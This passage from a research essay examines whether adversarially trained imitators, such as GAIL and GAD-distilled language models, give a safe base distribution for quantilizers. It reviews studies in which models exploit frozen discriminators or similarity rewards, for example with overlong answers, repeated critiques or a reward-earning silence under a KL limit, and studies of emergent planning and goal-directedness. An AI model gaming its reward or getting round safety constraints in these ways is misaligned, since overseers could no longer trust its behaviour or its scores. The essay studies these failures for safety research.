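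Their analysis also suggests why GAIL's reward lets poor behavior persist. For a state-action pair that the imitator visits 7.4 times as often as the expert, GAIL still gives 18% of the reward that it gives for a perfect match. The discovered formula gives less than 1%, so it discourages bad behavior more strongly, but only when the discriminator detects it.

### Imitators that outperform their demonstrators

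A faithful copy should score about as well as the demonstrator. When an imitator scores much higher, its behavior must differ from the demonstrator's in some way that affects the score.

Some methods are designed to outperform their demonstrators. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which infers a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better and extrapolates the trend beyond the best one. On Atari games and simulated robots, agents trained on this reward often scored more than twice as well as the best demonstration. Evidence that the demonstrators were safe therefore gives little reason to think such an agent is safe.

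Agents can also outperform the demonstrator when the method is only supposed to imitate. Chirra and colleagues trained GAIL agents to play *Asterix*, another simplified arcade game, with several ways of regularizing the discriminator. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the agents scored 1.18 with no regularization and 1.44 with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. With the other three regularizers, they scored between 0.22 and 0.52. The choice of regularization therefore determined whether the agent played far worse or far better than the demonstrator. The always-positive reward may explain the high scores, since it encourages the agent to survive longer, which gives it more time to collect points.

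A higher score doesn't always mean inhuman behavior. If a demonstrator makes occasional slips, an imitator that repeats the usual choices without the slips will score higher while taking only actions the demonstrator would take. Its density ratios could be close to 1. T-REX's doubled scores are harder to explain this way.

### Frozen and retrained discriminators

Language models allow a more direct test of whether a discriminator's errors lead to exploitation. The discriminator can give a complete answer a single score, so the per-step bias towards longer episodes does not arise. Most of this work concerns distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" model instead of a human demonstrator.

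Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts, using a method they call generative adversarial distillation (GAD). A discriminator compares the teacher's and the student's answers to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. Both the student and the discriminator first go through a warm-up, in which the student clones the teacher's answers.

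To test how much retraining matters, Chi and colleagues trained one discriminator on a warmed-up student's answers and then froze it. A student trained against this frozen discriminator began to exploit it after about 300 steps. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, or word fragments, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, Chi and colleagues saw no such behavior through thousands of steps.

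This is the best evidence that retraining can remove an exploit. But the experiment doesn't show that the frozen discriminator was a bad one. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that a perfect discriminator of this type scores each answer as log(t/w), plus a constant for the prompt. Here t is the teacher's probability for the answer and w is the probability under the student that the discriminator trained on. Suppose another student trains on this fixed score, with a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from w. By the formula of Korbak, Perez and Buckley, its target is proportional to:

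w·(t/w)^(1/β)

With β = 1, this is exactly the teacher's distribution. Chi and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which makes the exponent 1,000. If the teacher gives one answer 1% more often than the warmed-up student does, that answer would become about 21,000 times more likely relative to an answer that both give equally often. Their algorithm rescales the rewards, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, with such a weak penalty, training against even a perfect frozen discriminator would produce something close to a maximizer. Repeating the experiment with a stronger penalty would help show how much of the exploitation came from the discriminator's errors.

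A fixed measure of resemblance to people can fail in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to critique answers, with a reward for matching human critiques. When the reward measured how much of the human critique the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also accounted for excess worked for longer, but later in training the model began repeating identical critiques. The similarity reward rose while the reward for correct verdicts fell. The researchers then instructed the system that measured similarity to check for repetition first. Retraining a discriminator automates this kind of correction if the discriminator can detect the new exploit.

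### What remains after retraining

The absence of runaway answers doesn't mean that the student matches the teacher. Chi and colleagues report the average length of answers, in tokens, on four sets of test prompts. The figures for their largest student, a 14-billion-parameter model, are:

| Model | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 329 | 149 | 189 | 379 |
| Student before training | 322 | 202 | 252 | 475 |
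| Student after cloning | 319 | 151 | 200 | 403 |
| Student after adversarial training | 439 | 263 | 284 | 500 |

The cloned student's answers were within about 6% of the teacher's length on every set, while the adversarial student's were 32% to 77% longer than the teacher's. Chi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training preserves the student's original habits. This explanation fits SelfInst and Vicuna better than LMSYS and Dolly, where the adversarial student's answers also became much longer than they were before training. Chi and colleagues chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answer length was acceptable, so the table may understate the drift in length.

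The cloned student also shared more short phrases with the teacher. But GPT-4o, the judge, rated the adversarial student higher, and slightly above the teacher on all four sets. Chi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the adversarial student learned the teacher's general style instead of memorizing its wording. That is good for someone who wants a capable small model. For a base distribution, closeness to the demonstrator matters more than a judge's approval, and the cloned student was closer in both length and wording.

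Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the smallest student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Chi and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator need to be evenly matched. Developers can therefore improve the student only so far by making the discriminator more capable.

Ma and colleagues measured how well the discriminator could still recognize the student. In one GAD training run of 748 updates, it picked out the teacher's answer in 89% of fresh comparisons on average. If the total variation distance between two distributions is δ, the best possible accuracy at such comparisons is:

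1/2 + δ − δ²/2

An accuracy of 89% therefore requires a δ of at least 0.54. The true distance could be smaller if the discriminator memorized some of the teacher's answers earlier in training. But a 0.01-quantilizer's guarantee becomes empty once δ reaches 0.01, so these students are much too far from the teacher for resemblance alone to support the guarantee. Most of the difference is probably harmless style, though the accuracy figure doesn't establish that.

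In the same run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%, meaning that it scored the student's answers above the teacher's more often than not. The student may have been briefly exploiting an out-of-date discriminator. Ma and colleagues argue that a discriminator trained only on the latest answers can lose its ability to detect an earlier failure. For example, if a student stopped inventing facts and started refusing to answer, the discriminator would get little practice at penalizing invented facts, and the student could easily go back to inventing them.

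They solve this by keeping a pool of recent comparisons and drawing half of the discriminator's training data from it. Christiano had recommended training against all past strategies for a similar reason, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* trained its discriminator on stored data from earlier policies, mainly to reduce the amount of simulation. With the pool, accuracy fell below 50% once instead of six times, with a low of 46%. The students also improved by an average of 1 to 2 percentage points according to each of three judges.

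The pool makes the discriminator more stable but also changes what it rewards. Suppose the teacher answers with a list 80% of the time and the student has just reached 80%, but only half of the pooled answers are lists. Lists then make up 65% of the student examples given to the discriminator. It scores lists 0.77 higher than other answers, so training keeps increasing the student's share of lists even though the student already matches the teacher. The overshoot should be temporary, because the pool covers only about the last 16 steps. Ma and colleagues show that the pool makes the reward more accurate only if the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias.

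Training can also amplify small errors in the discriminator's scores. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found that the discriminator gave the student's eight answers nearly identical scores in about 8.5% of prompts, a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. The reinforcement learning algorithm divides the differences between scores by the spread of the scores, so a tiny difference can produce as large an update as a big one. Random errors in the scores can then determine which answers the student learns to repeat. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise, the highest-ranked answer changed in about one prompt in five.

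They addressed this by training the discriminator to spread each group's scores along a bell curve, and by enlarging the bigger differences before each update. The share of groups with nearly equal scores fell below 2%, and the rest of those groups each consisted of eight identical answers. On the main test set, a 3-billion-parameter student's score rose from 48.4 to 50.2, while the teacher scored 51.2.

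This improvement conflicts with the argument that an imitator has nothing left to gain once it matches the demonstrator, which relies on the reward becoming flat at that point. Dividing by the spread already keeps updates from shrinking when score differences are small, and the new training objective discourages flat scores. Even if a student matched the teacher perfectly, some of its answers would still rank above others, and training would make those answers more common. Cui and colleagues aimed to improve the quality of the answers and succeeded, but a developer who needs a base distribution would want the updates to shrink as the match improves.

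The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns more generally that, even with retraining, the model and its evaluator can settle into an equilibrium where the exploitation continues in a less visible form. It recommends checking the evaluator against outside information about human preferences. Chi and colleagues' experiment can't rule out such hidden exploitation, since they detected exploitation by its visible effects on the answers. To test for it, experimenters need a demonstrator whose true distribution they know.

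### Teacher hacking

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, built such a test with three language models. An "oracle" model stands in for the true human distribution, a teacher learns from the oracle's answers, and a student learns from the teacher. Because the oracle is a model, the experimenters can measure how far the student is from it, which they couldn't do with real people. They define "teacher hacking" as training that moves the student closer to the teacher but further from the oracle.

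Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's answers. The student kept getting closer to the teacher but began to move away from the oracle. The experimenters could detect this without the oracle, because the student's distance from the teacher had followed a regular mathematical curve and departed from it when the hacking began. Developers might be able to use that departure as a warning sign in real systems, where no oracle is available.

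The hacking did not occur when the teacher or the student generated new answers during training. Tiapkin and colleagues identify the diversity of the data as the main reason. Using more varied prompts or a larger fixed set of answers also helped and required less computation.

The student in these experiments learned by matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token, without a discriminator or reinforcement learning. So an imitator can exploit an imperfect stand-in for human behavior even without adversarial imitation, as when developers clone a model that is itself a clone. The remedy is easier to apply in that case, because a teacher model can produce any number of new answers, while adding to a fixed set of human recordings takes more work from people.

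This matters for a quantilizer if developers first train a large imitator of people and then distill it into a smaller model that serves as the base distribution. Drawing fresh samples from the large model during distillation should keep the small one from drifting away from human behavior, but the small model would still learn the large model's errors.

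## Whether reinforcement learning makes an imitator more goal-directed than supervised learning does

An imitator that exploited its learned reward during training may have kept only fixed habits. Or it may have learned to pursue whatever the reward favored, and would then keep pursuing it in situations that training didn't cover. Such a goal is worse for a quantilizer than a bad habit, because the plans that a goal produces are more likely to rank high by utility.

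*Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, an online essay, gives a common reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce a system with goals. Reinforcement learning rewards actions for their later consequences, so a policy that works toward certain outcomes scores well. Supervised learning may produce a search inside the network, for example for the word that best fits a sentence, but it doesn't reward attempts to change the world. The essay's author is unsure whether this distinction is real, and finds it odd that a different algorithm should produce goals when the task is nearly the same. A commenter relays an opposing argument from Yudkowsky, that any practical way of building a system that behaves like a powerful optimizer on one dataset will probably build one that also optimizes elsewhere. If that is right, an imitator's goal-directedness depends more on the demonstrations than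 on the training method.

### What would count as evidence

Experimenters can test whether a policy has a suspected goal by putting it in a situation where its usual actions no longer serve that goal. The policy will change its actions if it has the goal, but not if it has only habits. People adapt too, so a good imitator should adapt about as much as they do. If it adapts more than people would, or adapts to serve something they care less about, training has probably added a goal.

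Researchers can also look for planning inside the network. They often start with a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict, for example, an agent's next moves. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. To check whether it does, researchers alter the activity that seems to encode a plan and see whether the behavior changes to match. Even then, they may not know what the plan is for, since a faithful copy of a human planner and a planner with its own goal could both pass this test.

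### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a behavioral measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behavior. MEG measures how well a given utility function explains a system's behavior, whereas IRL looks for the reward that explains it best.

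The calculation starts with a family of Boltzmann-rational model policies, which choose actions with probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q now comes from the given utility function. At β = 0 the model policy acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. MEG is the advantage of the best-fitting model policy over random guessing when predicting the real policy π:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ_t ( log π_β(a_t|s_t) − log(1/n) ) ]

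Here n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the decisions in an episode. The score is never below zero, and it reaches log n per decision if the policy always takes the only optimal action. Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β cancels this out. Since β can be negative, a policy that always takes the worst action scores as high as one that always takes the best.

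In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse starts between two ends of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of log 2, or about 0.69. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability that this policy assigns to the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19.

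If a cloned policy and an adversarially trained one behave identically in the training environment, they get identical scores there. An experimenter can only tell them apart by changing the environment. Suppose the cheese was always on the left in training, and both mice learned to go left. The experimenter then places it on either side equally often:

| Environment | What the mouse does | Gets the cheese | MEG toward cheese |
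|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Always goes left | 100% | 0.69 |
| Changed | Always goes left | 50% | 0 |
| Changed | Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Changed | Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |

The result depends heavily on the choice of utility function. If the utility function rewarded being on the left, the mouse that always goes left would score 0.69 in the changed environment too. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is broad enough.

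The learned reward is therefore not always a good choice for this test. When AIRL succeeds completely, its function f is the log of the human probability for each action. Suppose drivers at a junction can only turn left or right, and turn left 70% of the time. The drivers and a perfect copy of them both score 0.08 for goal-directedness toward f. When GAIL succeeds completely, its reward is constant and every policy scores zero. A more useful test would measure goal-directedness toward outcomes, such as money earned or time saved, and compare the imitator's score with that of people in the same changed environment.

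When the utility function to test is unknown, the method can search a class of them for the one that best explains the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions on a small grid with a cliff. The scores fell toward zero as they made the policy more random. Enlarging the goal region also lowered the score for the true reward, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of deliberate optimization.

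They also proved that if, for example, an imitator's decisions affect next year's wealth only through this year's bank balance, it must score at least as high toward the balance as toward the wealth. A test can therefore detect some long-term goals over a shorter period than the goals cover. But the method requires running different policies in the environment and may be intractable for large problems. And a low score may only mean that the experimenter measured the wrong outcome.

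### Planning in Sokoban agents trained by reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence of planning inside a reinforcement learner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained for 250 million steps on an eight-by-eight board. Like GAIL's policy, the agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, but its reward came from solving puzzles rather than from a discriminator.

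Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction the agent would next enter it from and which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the agent's internal state did far better than probes given only the board. The directions decoded from the internal state formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes became more accurate when the experimenters made the agent stand still for the first five steps. In some levels, the agent appeared to form an obvious plan, find that it would fail, and replace it.

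To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's internal activity to mark squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and to point the agent or box toward the long route. When they altered the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box along it in 80.6%. Alterations of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

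In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the algorithm that a network of this type uses. Some of its connections encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. It extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path form.

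These studies show that reinforcement learning can produce a policy that plans toward the outcome it was trained to achieve. Neither compares the agent with a network trained to copy a good Sokoban player, so they don't show that reinforcement learning is necessary for such planning. Sokoban also requires an unusual amount of planning, so an adversarial imitator of a simpler activity might never learn to plan.

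### Look-ahead in a chess network trained by imitation

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues guessed that a network able to play chess well without an external search program would plausibly have to learn something like a search of its own. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested a related idea on the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They studied the network without the explicit search through possible moves that Leela normally uses.

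This network was trained with supervised learning on an earlier model's searches, which is close to behavioral cloning with a search program as the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning contributed only indirectly, through the self-play that had made the earlier model strong.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. They then replaced the network's internal activity on one square of the board with activity from a slightly different position. The effect was unusually large when they chose the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity there lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. A probe could identify this future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialized network.

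Supervised imitation of a planner can therefore produce look-ahead, as Krueger's argument about cloned planners implies. But Jenner and colleagues looked at only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, which a mesa-optimizer has to do. They also chose puzzles that were especially likely to require look-ahead.

The network sometimes computes the right answer but outputs a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined the moves that the network would have output if each layer had been the last. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles, most of which involved sacrificing a piece. Later layers increasingly shifted the output toward safe play, and altering the network to counter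 this shift recovered the right answer in 71.7% of the puzzles.

In these cases, the imitator was a worse optimizer than its demonstrator, since the search it learned to copy would almost always have chosen the right move. Krueger's concern is the opposite, that an imitator will learn to plan without the demonstrator's limits. These cases are weak evidence against that concern, because a puzzle with one winning move can show that an imitator plans too little but not that it plans too well. They also show that finding a planning mechanism inside an imitator isn't enough to predict its behavior.

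### Planning ahead in language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, so they are closer to a clone of human behavior than the Sokoban and chess networks are. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of planning, because a writer who has already chosen the rhyme can build the second line toward it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between first lines with different rhymes, and added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. The models then usually ended the second line with the new rhyme and changed the words leading up to it. For example, one model originally continued a line about a bird's wing with "where true joy will sing", but wrote "bathed in a golden light" when steered toward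 words like "night".

The tests covered models trained only by prediction and versions trained further to follow instructions. Both showed signs of planning, so a language model can acquire some planning without a reward. The signs were generally stronger after instruction training, but that training often includes supervised examples as well as reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

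Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter standard, under which a plan must cause both the later word and a context that leads up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters did this reliably. Suppressing the internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely, and amplifying the equivalent features in failed cases made the correct article more likely. The models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. Neither prediction-only models nor instruction-trained ones were better overall. The prediction-only models did slightly better at choosing "a" or "an", and the instruction-trained models did better on a task that involved counting. Hanna and Ameisen attribute such differences mostly to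 the training data.

Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that larger models encode the coming rhyme at the line break, but that most don't use this information. When they replaced the internal activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its completions. The effect was close to zero in the other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Those models attended to the first line's rhyming word throughout the second line. They may still choose words that lead up to a rhyme, as Maar and colleagues found, but they don't seem to form a separate plan at the line break.

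Choosing words to suit a rhyme is a very limited form of planning. Human poets do it too, so a faithful imitator should as well. These results make it less likely that an experimenter could tell an imitator trained by behavioral cloning from one trained adversarially just by checking whether it plans. Comparing how far ahead each one plans, and toward what goals, would be more informative.

### Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

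Other studies compare versions of the same language model trained with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning. They measure how well each version handles new situations and how far it has moved from the original model, but not whether it has acquired a goal.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reaches the same performance on a new task as supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. Models that diverged less on the new task also forgot less of their other abilities. *RL's Razor* attributes the difference to on-policy training, where the model learns from its own outputs instead of fixed external examples. The on-policy methods produced less divergence whether or not they also trained the model on bad answers.

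For example, suppose a model answers a question wrongly 90% of the time, correctly in a plain style 9% of the time, and correctly in an ornate style 1% of the time. If all the demonstrations are ornate, successful supervised training makes every answer ornate, so that style becomes 100 times as common. An idealized reinforcement learner that is rewarded for any correct answer, and changes the model no more than necessary, would give 90% plain answers and 10% ornate ones, making each style 10 times as common as before. A 0.1-quantilizer would produce the same distribution if it started from the same model and ranked answers by correctness.

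*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning moves the model less and causes less forgetting. But supervised training on answers generated by a reinforcement learner reduced forgetting too, which again suggests that the source of the training data matters more than the use of a reward. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only moderate, at 0.52. The study's divergence also weights outputs by how likely the starting model was to produce them, so it is a poor measure of newly invented plans, the kind that threaten a quantilizer's guarantee.

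Newer work suggests the same. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (October 2026), a paper on classification tasks, cites a finding that supervised training on approximately on-policy data reduces forgetting. It also describes a method that needs no explicit reward, in which a teacher that has seen a demonstration supervises the student's own attempts. The paper cites a 2025 result that reinforcement learning generalized better than supervised fine-tuning when the rules of a reasoning task or the visual conditions changed.

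We would expect a policy that pursues a goal to cope with changed rules, so the 2025 result somewhat supports the view that reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed. The result could equally reflect a better understanding of the task. The smaller change from the starting model is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning must transform a model's behavior.

These findings only partly carry over to adversarial imitation. Staying near the starting model is reassuring if that model already matches people. If it doesn't, an imitator has to move toward the demonstrations, and the larger movement of supervised training may be what a base distribution needs. Chi and colleagues' adversarial students kept some of their original habits and wrote longer answers than their teacher, which may be an example of moving too little. A learned reward can also contain errors that a check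 for correct answers does not, so a long adversarial run could move a model much further than we would expect from these comparisons.

### An experiment that would compare the two directly

Researchers have directly compared cloned and adversarial imitators many times, usually on task performance. Ho and Ermon did so for simulated robots, and Chi and colleagues for language models. The MAGICAL benchmark, which Sam Toyer and others introduced in 2020, tests both kinds of imitator in environments that differ from those in the demonstrations. But success at a task doesn't show whether an imitator behaves as a person would or pursues a learned reward. The planning and fine-tuning studies are more relevant to that question, but none includes an adversarial imitator, so their evidence is indirect.

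A direct test could use a simulated warehouse where people carry parcels along a painted lane. During the demonstrations, the lane is always the shortest route. In the test, a new gap between two shelves offers a shortcut in half of the layouts and leads to a detour in the other half. People following habit would take the lane in both cases. The experimenters would freeze the learned reward after training and check that it scores the shorter route higher. AIRL is better suited to this than GAIL, because its reward is meant to remain usable after training.

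The cloned and adversarial imitators would have the same architecture, starting weights and demonstrations. The experimenters would choose versions that predict human actions equally well in ordinary layouts, then stop all training before the test. They would also record people in the new layouts, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an imitator had an added goal or was showing ordinary human flexibility.

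A third imitator could learn by DAgger, which is on-policy but has no learned reward. It would help separate the effect of on-policy training from the effect of a learned reward, but it would require extra work from the demonstrators.

Suppose people use a helpful gap 20% of the time and never use an unhelpful one. Possible results, with MEG measured toward taking the shorter route, include:

| Who is choosing | Uses a helpful gap | Takes the shorter route overall | MEG |
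|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 60% | 0.02 |
| An imitator that only follows the lane | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| A faithful imitator | 20% | 60% | 0.02 |
| An imitator that pursues short trips | 80% | 90% | 0.37 |

If only the adversarial imitator scored well above people, the learned reward would be the likely cause. If the DAgger imitator did too, on-policy training would be a better explanation. If the clone did as well, that would support Krueger's argument, which applies to imitation by any method. The experimenters could then repeat Bush and colleagues' intervention, marking the gap as a place the imitator will never go, to check whether an internal plan caused the high scores.

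As a further check, the experimenters could vary the time saved. An imitator that pursues short trips should use the gap more often as the saving grows, and they could compare this increase with the one in people. They could also calculate density ratios. In the example, the imitator that pursues short trips uses a helpful gap four times as often as people do, which by itself would raise a quantilizer's ceiling by at most a factor of four. But if a plan contained ten independent choices of this kind, the plan that takes every shortcut could be about a million times as likely under the imitator as among people.

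## Whether cloning or cautious imitation gives a safer base distribution

Developers who don't trust an adversarial imitator can instead clone human behavior or build a cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. Adversarial methods became popular because demonstrations are often scarce and because cloned policies drift into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Recent theory suggests that this drift is less serious for some tasks than it had seemed. But cloned policies are also weak in unprecedented situations, and a quantilizer can amplify that weakness.

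### When cloning is enough

Suppose a clone makes a mistake on one step in 10,000 and never recovers. On a 1,000-step task, about 10% of its runs go wrong, and those runs spend half their steps off course on average. Across all runs, that averages about 50 bad steps per run. Doubling the task's length roughly quadruples that number. An imitator that made mistakes at the same rate but recovered immediately would average only 0.1 bad steps per run.

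Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this reasoning is too pessimistic for clones that learn by maximizing the log probability of the recorded actions. Longer plans give a clone more chances to err, but each recording also contains more information. Write h(x) for the human probability of a complete plan x and m(x) for the clone's. If the learner chooses among N policies and has n recorded plans, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

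Σ (√m(x) − √h(x))² ≤ 2·log(N/δ)/n

The bound does not include the length of the plans. Length can affect it indirectly, through N, if the clone has separate parameters for each step, but most modern networks use the same parameters for every step. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can do better in general, even one that can question the demonstrator during training. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

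The bound suits a quantilizer because it compares complete plans. If people cause a disaster one time in a million and the sum on the left is at most 0.000081, the clone causes it at most once in 10,000 attempts, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most once in 100. With a million candidate policies, guaranteeing a sum that small with 95% confidence takes about 415,000 recordings. That is 14 times the number of sampled plans needed to test the imitator directly, but the bound also covers disasters that testers would not recognize. A large network can represent far more than a million policies, so for real systems the bound would require an unrealistic amount of data.

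It also assumes that one of the N policies is exactly the demonstrator's. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if none is, cloning can multiply the error of the best available policy by roughly the number of steps. For 1,000-step plans, an unavoidable error of one in a million could become one in a thousand, which is too large for the quantilizer in the example.

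Robots face a harder problem because their actions are continuous. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a simple clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem easy to control. The result applies to every method that learns from recordings alone, including IRL without practice in the environment. More flexible policies can reduce the problem, and demonstrations that are varied enough can avoid it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting more exploratory data and having the clone commit to several actions at a time.

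Demonstrators also slip. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that must perform as well as the expert would without slips. If the expert slips on a fraction η of steps, the number of recordings that cloning needs grows like (1 − η)^(−T), where T is the number of steps. With 1% slips and 1,000 steps, that factor is about 23,000. A learner that can ask the same fallible expert about situations it reaches itself needs a number that grows only with the square of T.

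This result matters less for a quantilizer's safety, because the evidence that people seldom cause disasters already includes their slips. Foster and colleagues' bound applies to imitating the fallible human. Slips do make the quantilizer less useful. If a task requires a plan with no slips and only one plan in 23,000 has none, a 0.01-quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in 230 attempts on average.

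Adversarial imitation therefore has the clearest advantage when demonstrations are few and practice is easy to arrange. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives a minimum amount of practice that a learner needs, which shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows. Once demonstrations are plentiful, the theory no longer implies that practice is necessary.

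### Simple behavior in unprecedented situations

All these results concern situations like the recorded ones. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens in other situations when an agent maximizes a flawed reward while staying close to a purely predictive model of a trusted person. A limit on the KL divergence from the agent to the model keeps them close, as in chatbot training.

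An agent can be close to a model that is close to a person and still be far from the person, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the person never takes some action, while the model and the agent both take it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from agent to model is zero, and the divergence from person to model, which cloning reduces, is only 0.005 nats, but the divergence from agent to person is infinite.

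Their main theorem shows how an agent could exploit this. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that might describe the person's behavior. Each program has an initial weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. The predictor then reweights the programs by how well they predicted the person's past actions.

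Take any program that describes the person well, and write a variant that behaves identically until some event E happens for the first time. After that, the variant searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target v and follows it. The extra instructions have a length of:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes its argument, U is the utility function, ξ is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. Until E happens, the original and the variant make identical predictions, so no data can favor one over the other. The variants together keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. When E happens, the predictor must give the utility-seeking policy at least that much probability, so an agent can switch to that policy entirely with a KL divergence of at most Δ bits.

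The theorem holds for any target below the best achievable utility, however safely the person behaves. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. A baby encounters simple new events all the time, while an adult's new events take longer to describe. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Self-driving cars, for example, keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

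They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model far weaker than the best models of 2026. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, the original Mixtral model wrote the student's side, and another model rewarded the agent for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

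The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence allowed many replies in a short conversation. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence after several silences. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

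A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. The agent was therefore probably further from the people who wrote the training data than from the model of them. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the limits, silence was about as common under the 10-nat limit and more common under the 20-nat limit, although the average divergence per token had fallen.

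The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a predictive model allows simple behavior and that reinforcement learning finds it, but not that policies with near-maximal reward are usually simple, as the theorem requires. Also, no real network evaluates every possible program. Still, removing adversarial training from the base does not restore the guarantee that a human base distribution provides, because a clone can give some probability to plans that no person would carry out. An adversarial imitator has no clear advantage, since its discriminator also lacks human data about unprecedented events.

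### Replacing the KL penalty with a quantilizer

A quantilizer limits the damage much more than a KL penalty does, because it caps the density ratio of every plan and the KL divergence is only an average. Suppose people would never carry out a certain plan, the base gives it some small probability, and it has the highest utility. The most often that each agent could choose it is:

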